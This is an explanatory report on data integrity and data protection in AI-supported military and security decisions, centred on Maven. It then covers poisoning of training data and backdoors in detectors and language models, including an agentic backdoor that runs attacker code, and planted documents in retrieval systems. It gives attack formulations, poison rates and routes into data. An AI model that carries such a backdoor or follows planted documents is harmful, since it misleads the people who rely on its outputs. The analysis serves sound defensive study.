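# Data integrity and data protection in AI-supported security decisions

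## How data reaches a security decision

Armed forces, intelligence services, police and border agencies make many decisions with the help of software that sorts large amounts of data. For example, a border officer may see a risk score beside a traveller's name, and an artillery staff may see a list of vehicles that a program has found in satellite pictures. Such software, called a decision support system, gathers and analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to a person who decides. Its usefulness depends on data integrity, which means that the data is what its source recorded, nobody has improperly changed it, and it is accurate and current enough for its use. Whether the system is lawful depends largely on data protection, the legal rules on collecting, using, keeping and sharing information about identifiable people.

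Decision support systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the early ones as intricate decision trees, to which engineers gradually added expert knowledge. With machine learning, developers instead give a model many examples, called training data, and the model learns patterns from them. Operational data are the records, documents and sensor readings that the system takes in during use. A fault in the training data can affect every later output of the model, whereas a fault in the operational data affects the case at hand and anything later derived from it.

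The main reason for automating the work is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that before automated tools his colleagues spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

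### Situational awareness

Most of these systems support situational awareness. The usual definition, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1988, has three levels: perceiving the elements in an area, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies these levels to military AI.

When a vehicle appears in a satellite picture, perception means that an observer or a model registers an object of a certain size at a certain place and time. Comprehension means recognizing the object as a missile launcher that belongs to a particular unit. Projection means estimating that the launcher will move before morning. Each level depends on those below it, as IEEE's *Situational Awareness* explains, so a wrong date or position in perception leads to errors in the projection.

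The levels also differ in how far they can be checked. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that when a model identifies a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. A forecast of enemy intentions can't be checked this way. Pfaff uses John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data often helps to find, and mysteries, such as intent and deception, which more data does not automatically solve. Data checks are therefore most useful early, while the model's claim can still be compared with sensor data.

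Correct data must also reach the person who needs it. The National Academies stress that a team lacks situational awareness if the member whose task requires a piece of information does not have it, even if other members do. Correcting a record in one headquarters does not help a commander in another who works from an older copy.

### The Maven Smart System

The US armed forces' Maven Smart System has the fullest public record of any software in this family, which also includes Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and several Chinese experiments. Palantir is the main builder of the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 as a way to label drone imagery. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, lists the system's inputs as satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports. US Central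 Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS takes that figure from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and adds that people in the industry report a significant increase since.

Use of the system has spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, now has it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its extension to logistics, readiness and budget data. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and NATO is also introducing it (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC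 Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

Maven's interface is a map. Models search live satellite or drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the same program, a user can select a box, compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, has provided these language functions. A 2026 Pentagon order requires suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic is contesting the order in court.

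*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes such systems more generally by six functions. They take in and organise many kinds of data, generate insights for individual users, let those users build their own displays and reports, automate steps that carry out a decision, share a common body of knowledge, and exchange data directly with older systems. Direct exchange removes manual retyping, a steady source of error, but a wrong entry can then pass from one system to the next without anyone reading it.

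The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its Scarlet Dragon exercises. In exercises, some of them with live fire at practice targets, the corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell and matched the performance of the cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS infers from Maven's design that it can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigour, but the evidence in its account concerns speed and headcount, neither of which measures how often a target was the wrong one.

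### From a satellite image to an order

Public accounts of Maven and similar systems make it possible to reconstruct the route of a single vehicle from the satellite to the commander.

The first step is collection, for example when a military or commercial satellite records an image with a time and position. The satellite's operator, or anyone who relays the file, could alter it. The people being photographed can also mislead viewers by hiding vehicles, parking decoys or arranging real vehicles deceptively. In one of Pfaff's examples, soldiers who notice oddly spaced armoured vehicles have to consider whether the spacing is a feint. An enemy can also use spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real.

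A computer-vision model then puts a box and a label on the vehicle. What the model can recognise depends on labels that people attached to training images long before, millions of them in Maven's case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists the openings that this kind of work gives an attacker: insiders, paid crowds of labellers, public datasets that developers copy from the web, and the sites where they share ready-made models. Probasco counted at least 21 private companies involved in Maven's development, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. Not all of them will have handled training data, but the Army had to trust each company's work.

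The system next stores the detection as a record with a time, a place and a source. An administrator, or an intruder who has gained an administrator's rights, can change that record. Disorganized record-keeping also causes errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe US air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, so the copies at different commands stop matching. They warn that these version errors risk collateral damage or fire on friendly troops. Provenance, the record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it, lets an analyst trace the vehicle back to its image. Pfaff mentions that tampering is easier to detect when records depend on one another, because a forger who changes one must also change the related ones.

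Fusion joins the detection to other material about the same thing. In one common method, the software creates an "object" for a person, place or vehicle and links every source's reports about it to that object. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an illustrative case that combines satellite images of concealed vehicles, intercepted talk between enemy commanders, and social media posts by civilians nearby. Once social media is included, anyone who can post publicly can affect the record. False matches can also happen without an attacker. If the software attaches a civilian lorry's movements to the launcher's object, the object will be wrong even if every report is accurate.

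The models turn the fused record into output for a person to read. In the case Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, this is a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. A language model may first fetch documents and then answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation), so anyone who can plant a document in the collection it searches can affect the answer. The model's supplier can also influence the output, as can anyone who has hidden a backdoor in the model, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The confidence level is a weak protection because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, image classifiers can attach high confidence to a wrong label.

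An analyst compares the box with the image, accepts or rejects the label, and reports the result. Analysts catch errors but can also add them, for example by shortening "possible launcher" to "launcher". They also have limited time to check. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

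Finally, the commander sees the target and the options for striking it, and approves or refuses. If the commander approves, Maven can send the target data and the firing order straight to an artillery unit. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the system has already shaped the choice before the human sees it. Both can be true, and the second point explains why the earlier steps matter so much. A commander can catch a false record only if something on the screen gives reason to doubt it. After the strike, the damage assessment returns to the system as new data, so an error from the first strike can carry over into the data used for the next.

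### Where bad data comes from and where it enters

Bad data can come from an adversary, neglect or skewed collection. An adversary falsifies data on purpose. Neglect leaves data outdated, incomplete or mislabelled. Skewed collection produces records that may each be correct but together misrepresent the situation in which they are used. The remedy depends on the cause. Maintenance corrects neglected data, but it does not stop an adversary, who studies the defence and changes method. Checking records one at a time does not detect skew.

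An adversary can attack the data used in a security decision at training, retrieval or sensing. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of data that a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its behaviour or output. At the sensing stage, the attacker deceives the instrument and needs no access to a computer. Errors caused by neglect and skewed data also enter at these three stages.

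| | Adversary | Neglect | Skewed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | False examples or labels in the training set | No retraining after conditions have changed | Winter images for a model that must find tanks in a desert |
| **Retrieval** | A planted document in the files that the system searches | Supply reports with missing or wrong figures | Many reports on one district, few on the next |
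| **Sensing** | A decoy, or a false position signal | A camera with a wrong clock | Only low-resolution images of the area |

Several of these entries have practical examples. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the Army's ammunition and fuel reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. They also cite the desert tanks as a classic case of unrepresentative training data.

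A technical safeguard such as a digital seal would confirm that the image of the decoy is exactly what the satellite recorded and that nobody has altered the file since, but it would not show that the object is a decoy. Only accuracy, the last part of integrity, fails here, and detecting that failure usually requires a second, independent source.

### Integrity, secrecy and data protection

Suppose the vehicle is a private car and a roadside camera adds its number plate to the record. The record is now personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. Integrity requires the plate, place and time to be correct, and secrecy requires that only people with the proper clearance see them. Data protection law requires the agency to have a legal basis for holding the record and limits how the agency may use, keep and share it. A tank's position also raises integrity and secrecy concerns,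 but usually not data protection concerns.

Data can be accurate, lawfully held or well guarded without being all three. An agency may securely store an accurate record that it has no right to keep, or lawfully hold a record that names the wrong car. If a secret record is false, the error is harder to find because fewer people can check it. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to have compiled 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues call the legality of that collection uncertain and the reliability of the system unclear. A court could settle the legal question without resolving whether the system is reliable.

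*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks partly by the property that the attacker wants to violate: availability, integrity or privacy. An attacker can extract personal details from a model without changing any records, or poison its training data without learning anything secret.

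Controls, too, tend to serve one aim at a time. Maven can restrict what each user sees by role and clearance, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. That protects secrecy, but it does not test whether a record is true or whether the law allows anyone to hold it. The aims can also conflict. Cross-checking works better when more people and systems can see the data, while secrecy and data protection both restrict access. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to remove the barriers that keep data inside individual units. They grant that the units' worries are reasonable, because others may misread the data or not understand its limits, and the people who compiled a spreadsheet are often the ones who know which columns not to trust.

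## Poisoned training data

Nobody knows a large model's training data as well as a military unit knows its own spreadsheets. A language model learns from billions of words, and the developers of a vehicle detector may copy thousands of labelled pictures from public sources. An attacker who adds misleading examples to such a collection does not need access to the finished system, because training builds the fault into the model.

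### How examples become behaviour

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells civilian cars, military trucks and tanks apart. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in a picture and returns a score for each of the three classes. During training, the software compares the scores with the label a person gave the picture and calculates the loss, a number that is large when they don't match. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the parameters fit the examples as a whole.

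Training treats a false label exactly like a true one. If enough pictures of tanks are labeled "truck", the parameters that minimize the loss will classify tanks as trucks. The error is then spread across millions of parameters, and inspecting them does not show which pictures caused it.

Language models train in much the same way, but they learn to predict the next piece of text instead of a label. Developers first train them on huge collections of web text (pretraining), then on smaller sets of chosen questions and answers and on human ratings (post-training). Hershkovitz points out that routine checks can miss poison at each stage. Cleaning steps that even out the data or remove duplicates may also remove the irregularities that would have exposed the tampering. The final test uses clean examples, on which a skillfully poisoned model performs normally.

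### The attacker's problem

Poisoning is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let $D$ be the honest training data, $P$ the poisoned examples and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The developer, who does not know about $P$, fits the model to everything:

$$\hat{\theta}(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D \cup P} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input such as a picture, $y$ is its label, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output and $L$ is the loss. The attacker chooses $P$ with the result of that training in mind:

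$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \,\in\, C} A\big(\hat{\theta}(P)\big)$$

$A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. $C$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, for example "at most 250 documents" or "pictures but not labels". An attacker who only alters existing examples replaces part of $D$, but the structure stays the same.

The choice of $A$ separates the main aims. A saboteur wants the model to be wrong as often as possible. Someone who plants a backdoor wants two things at once:

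$$A(\theta) = \sum_{x} L\big(f_\theta(x \oplus t),\, y_t\big) + \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

The first sum is small when inputs that carry the trigger $t$ receive the attacker's chosen label $y_t$. The second sum is small when ordinary inputs receive the correct label, so an accuracy test on ordinary inputs does not reveal the poisoning.

Attackers can rarely solve this problem exactly because they would have to retrain the model for each candidate $P$, and outsiders usually do not know the model's design or the rest of the data. Most attacks therefore use a simple rule, such as putting the same mark on many pictures with the same label. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the model.

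### False labels, correct labels and triggers

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the content. Hershkovitz gives the example of a drone-image system that is trained on images of enemy vehicles labelled "civilian truck" and then under-reports threats. The attacker must control the labels, which a labelling contractor can do but someone who posts pictures online usually cannot. Anyone who compares a picture with its label can see the mismatch.

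Clean-label poison avoids that weakness. The attacker makes small changes to the picture but leaves its correct label in place. In one form, a picture still looks like a truck to a person but produces internal values in the model close to those of a tank, so the model learns to treat that kind of tank as a truck. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, consider this the more realistic case because the attacker needs access only to the raw data. It is difficult to make a change that reviewers cannot see but that is strong enough to affect the model.

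A backdoor can use false or correct labels, and its distinguishing feature is the trigger, which may be a patch on a vehicle, a pattern in a picture or a phrase in a document. Researchers classify backdoors by their effect. In an all-to-one backdoor, everything that carries the trigger receives the same wrong label, so a camera might classify any person, vehicle or drone with a certain sticker as a safe object. In an all-to-all backdoor, different classes have different triggers and different wrong labels, which causes general confusion. *SCR* (2026) describes the common assumption that the attacker contributes images and can alter some of them, and sometimes their labels, but does not control the model or the training.

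| Attack | What the attacker must control before training | What the attacker needs during use |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels | Nothing |
| Correctly labelled poison | The content of some examples, but not their labels | Nothing, unless the poison plants a backdoor |
| Backdoor with false labels | The content and labels of some examples | The trigger must appear in the input |
| Direct tampering with the model | The parameters or the training process | The trigger, if the tampering plants a backdoor |

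The case in the last row requires no poisoned data. A contractor with access to the model's parameters could change them so that the model classifies any image with a small symbol as "friendly".

Detectors offer attackers more options than simple classifiers because a detector locates objects as well as labelling them. An attacker may want the detector to miss an object, mislabel it, put it in the wrong place or report one that does not exist. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* cites attacks that make objects disappear and others that make them appear.

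Attackers can also poison training data to target one group of people without using a trigger. Hershkovitz describes a model for flagging online radicalisation that works normally for most users but rates posts from one minority as high-risk. Its average accuracy barely changes, so a developer would have to test the groups separately to notice the problem.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe an attacker's strength as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

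They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they made versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained each version three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

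The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size. The attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

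The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the 13-billion-parameter model trained on. At the older benchmark of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

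Further training on clean text weakened one backdoor in a separate experiment with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack almost always succeeded at first, but its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but three mixtures were too few to establish a rule.

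The main result is limited in scope. Gibberish is harmless and fairly easy to plant, and the models are small by current standards. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing faulty code. It also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen page into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

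### Follow-up experiments in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

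The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that the target's own requests already contained, which means the attacker does not have to deliver a trigger. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, the figure was 10.5%. Both figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

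Small amounts of poison were far less effective here than in the gibberish experiment. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents made up 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. The two experiments differ in several ways, including post-training, so the difficulty of the behaviour may not explain the whole gap. The gap still makes 250 documents a poor estimate of what a damaging attack would need.

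The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is mixed. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tests attempts to give models a general preference, such as for one aircraft maker over another. At a 0.1% poison rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies' results may differ because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations corrects a general preference, but those conversations never contain the hidden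 trigger, so the backdoor remains.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned pictures, each with a white patch and a false label. When other digits carried the patch, the classifier gave them the attacker's label 9.8% of the time. The rate rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures to the training data. In a language-model test, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone, but with 100,000 clean ones added, the model showed the attacker's chosen behaviour in 72.0% of responses to prompts with the trigger.

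Clarke and colleagues explain that the poisoned examples always combine the trigger with the same kind of task, so a model trained only on these examples tends to link the odd behaviour to the task. When the data also includes clean examples, in which the task appears without the trigger or the odd behaviour, the model links the behaviour to the trigger instead. An agency that screens each supplier's data separately could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful once it is combined with the rest. Clean data alone does not create the effect, and Clarke and colleagues also found that the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

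Poisoned data can also lower a model's general quality. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), how much quality falls as the poisoned share rises depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed.

### Poisoned detectors for military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran one of the few published poisoning tests on military images. Large public datasets of such images are scarce, so they assembled 1,456 pictures containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on versions of the training set in which a share of the pictures carried a small coloured patch and the false label "military truck". The attack was meant to make the detectors label anything photographed with the patch as a military truck.

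The table shows the range of results across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines missed and false identifications on clean pictures, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Share of pictures poisoned | Detector | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | YOLOv3 / YOLOv10 | – | 94.2% / 94.9% |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| 30% | YOLOv3 | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
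| 30% | YOLOv10 | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

The attacker had to poison at least 30% of the pictures to succeed more than one time in ten, and at that level the detectors were visibly worse at their normal work. The detectors also mistook many clean pictures for military trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than that for pictures with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the false labels probably had more effect than the patch. A developer could have noticed the problem by looking through the data or testing the detector on correctly labelled pictures.

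These percentages are far higher than 0.00016%, but the dataset had only 1,456 pictures. Even 40% of them is only 582, so both experiments involved hundreds of poisoned examples. Nobody has tested whether a few hundred would be enough in a military dataset of millions. Most of the pictures were taken from the ground, and the team added the patches digitally, whereas an adversary would have to attach a physical patch to a vehicle and rely on it being visible.

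Newer attacks may be harder to notice. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a detector misidentify everyday objects such as birds, cars and aeroplanes while preserving its performance on clean images. An attack therefore does not always cause the loss of accuracy that would have exposed the one in the Dutch test.

### Ways into the training data

Liezenga and colleagues write that developing military image recognition without public datasets or ready-made models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. A fault in public material can therefore reach a classified system, even one with no connection to the internet.

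For most people, the way to poison training data is through scraped web pages. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a domain expires, its new owner can put different pictures at addresses still on the list. Wikipedia distributes its text in periodic snapshots, so an edit made shortly before a snapshot can remain in training data after volunteers have corrected the live page. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

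Graf and colleagues estimated how likely an attacker is to get text into training data by posting comments on other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. The researchers put the likely range at 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

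That comparison makes the attack look easier than it may be. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment, and real websites may block automated posts in ways that the archived pages do not show. The same analysis found that text in automated advertisements would almost never reach training data, because the archive stores a version of the page without it.

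Backdoors can also spread through shared models. When developers download a ready-made model and adapt it, any backdoor in it may remain. Hershkovitz describes attackers who upload a harmful model under a name almost identical to that of a trusted one. Outsourcing the training gives an attacker even more control, since a dishonest service can change the data, the procedure or the finished parameters before it returns the model.

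Hired labellers control the labels, so they can carry out label flipping. In a project the size of the Dutch test, one person responsible for a third of the pictures could have carried out the attack alone. In a larger project, the damage one labeller could do depends on how the work is divided and whether a second person checks it. Souly and colleagues note that language-model developers also often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but they say researchers have studied this risk less than web poisoning. Insiders on the development team are in an even stronger position because they may know the model's design, the filters and the tests.

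Poisoned training data can also come from a system's own operation. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, assume that developers keep fine-tuning models on data from daily operations. If they do, a decoy that deceives a sensor can later become a training example unless someone identifies it first.

### A proposal to poison adversaries' models

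States could also attack through these routes. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison the military models of adversaries such as China and Russia (*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, Lieber Institute, 2025). The Lieber Institute is part of the US Military Academy at West Point, but Conti writes in a personal capacity.

The argument for poisoning adversaries' training data starts from their growing reliance on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. Drones whose models were trained on corrupted images might misidentify US vehicles. Poisoning data takes fewer resources than detecting it, and it can begin before a war. Even the suspicion of poisoning may help, because commanders who distrust their software may return to slower human methods.

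Conti would place the operations under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action. Covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the US role, and it requires a formal finding by the president and notification of Congress. The operations could use human sources in laboratories, suppliers and data repositories. Conti considers recruiting an engineer on the adversary's side the option most likely to succeed, but also the riskiest.

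Conti concedes several objections to the proposal. Adversaries could retaliate, and the United States is particularly exposed because its armed forces and their suppliers use open, commercial and foreign data. Adversaries are also developing ways to check their data and monitor their models. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States. Poisoning could also weaken trust in AI worldwide. Conti argues that national security and the protection of US troops justify the risk, given legal oversight and careful targeting. Planners would follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, when Conti does not regard them as binding on such operations. They would target only military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

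The Dutch results make that last condition hard to meet. Detectors trained on enough poisoned data to respond to the patch also mislabelled clean pictures, and a model that confuses tanks with trucks may cause a weapon to fire on trucks. A more refined backdoor might avoid this, but the attacker could not easily test it on the adversary's actual model or know whether later training had weakened it. Poison in a public dataset would also reach everyone who trains on it, including US companies and allies. An insider could aim more narrowly, but the operation would be much more dangerous.

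### Known cases

Hershkovitz's primer, published in April 2026, contains no confirmed poisoning of a fielded military, intelligence, police or border model. It presents four main cases. In 2016, users quickly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it. In 2023, researchers showed that attackers could poison Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of web images. The Russian-linked Pravda Network has placed manipulated material in Wikipedia, and this material may enter training data or the documents that a system retrieves. In a 2018 study, small changes to patient data misled a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

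The primer's summary says that poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but a later chapter calls attacks on the training of language models "largely theoretical" in deployed systems. The experiments fit the later chapter's description better, because the researchers poisoned models that they had trained or adapted themselves. Still, the lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, and an agency that discovered one would have good reason to keep quiet, both to hide its weakness and to avoid telling the attacker that the method had worked.

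## Planted documents in retrieval and open-source intelligence

Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, which may take months. An attacker can get a faster result, without changing the model, by planting a false document in the collection that a retrieval-augmented generation system searches. The system can repeat the document's false claims the same day.

### How the system finds an answer

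Suppose a staff officer asks whether the bridge at a certain town can carry tanks. Software has already split the collection's reports into passages and turned each one into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages on similar subjects have similar vectors, and the stored vectors form the index.

When the question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and scores every passage for similarity. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write the score of document $d$ for question $q$ as:

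$$S(q,d) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(q),\, f_T(d)\big)$$

The functions $f_Q$ and $f_T$ produce the two vectors, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is often the cosine of the angle between them. The software ranks the passages by score and gives the top few, often five, to a language model with the question. The model writes the answer.

The score measures relevance, not truth. An old engineering survey, yesterday's patrol report and a forged message can all rank highly because they are all about the bridge.

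### What a planted document must do

For the attack to work, the search must fetch the planted document and the document must change the answer:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{fetched})$$

A text that copies the officer's question word for word will rank highly, but it may not change the model's answer when four genuine reports are retrieved with it. In 2024, Zou, Geng and colleagues built an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which each planted document combined text resembling the question, so that it would rank highly, with text supporting the false answer. Thornton (2026) reports in *Semantic Chameleon* that the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on standard question sets. However, the attacker could plant several documents for each question, which makes it easier to outnumber the genuine ones.

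Lu and colleagues tested an attack that plants only one document per question. The document presents the false answer as an update. It mentions what people used to believe, describes invented events that changed the facts, and names authorities who supposedly agree. They tested 100 questions from each of three public question sets on four small language models. The attack succeeded on 86–91% of the questions in one set, 74–80% in another and 61–63% in the third. Under the same one-document limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 22–46%.

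In the first question set, a PoisonedRAG document ranked first for 90% of questions and a ToxicRAG document for only 47%, yet the ToxicRAG documents changed far more answers. Low rank therefore does not explain PoisonedRAG's weaker results. Documents written as updates are a particular problem for intelligence work because analysts have good reason to prefer a newer report to an older one. For example, a forged message that engineers have reinforced a bridge looks like an ordinary correction.

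Planted documents were easy to retrieve in these tests. Two of the collections held no more than 200 genuine passages, although the full versions hold millions. In the third, with 9,139 passages, the search fetched a planted document for only 66% of questions. Lu and colleagues used only vector search and tested no defences, so their figures are better evidence of how persuasive a fetched document is than of how often a search of a large archive would fetch it.

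Retrieval poisoning is easier to undo than training poisoning. Once an administrator deletes the document and its index entry, new answers no longer draw on it, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining. The system can also list the passages behind an answer, which makes the false passage easier to find. But until someone deletes the document, it can affect the answer to every question it matches, and deletion does not correct reports that people have already written from false answers. The attacker has to guess what users will ask, much as someone who plants a backdoor has to arrange for the trigger to appear.

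### Combining keyword and vector search

Many search systems also use keywords, usually with a formula called BM25 that rewards exact word matches. A combined search mixes the two scores, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d)$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the vector score, $\hat{b}$ is the keyword score and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

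Thornton tested combined vector and keyword search as a defence on 67,941 documents from a computer-security forum. Each of 50 attacks planted a pair of documents, one mostly harmless and one with the harmful content, and succeeded if both reached the top five results. Vector search alone retrieved both documents in 19 attacks (38%), while combined search did so in none, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The attacker had adjusted the wording to move each document's vector towards the question, but the documents contained too few of the question's words to score well on keywords.

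An attacker who knew about the combined search did much better. Thornton tuned new pairs to both scores and ran 25 trials at each setting, and the search fetched both documents every time. The paper gives a lower success rate of 20–44% because it counts a trial as a success only if the pair also stays out of the results for most ordinary questions. By the same standard, the original attack on vector search succeeded in only 3 of 50 cases (6%), so the informed attacker did better against the defence than the uninformed one did without it. Part of the difference may be because Thornton cut the collection to 2,000 documents for the second test.

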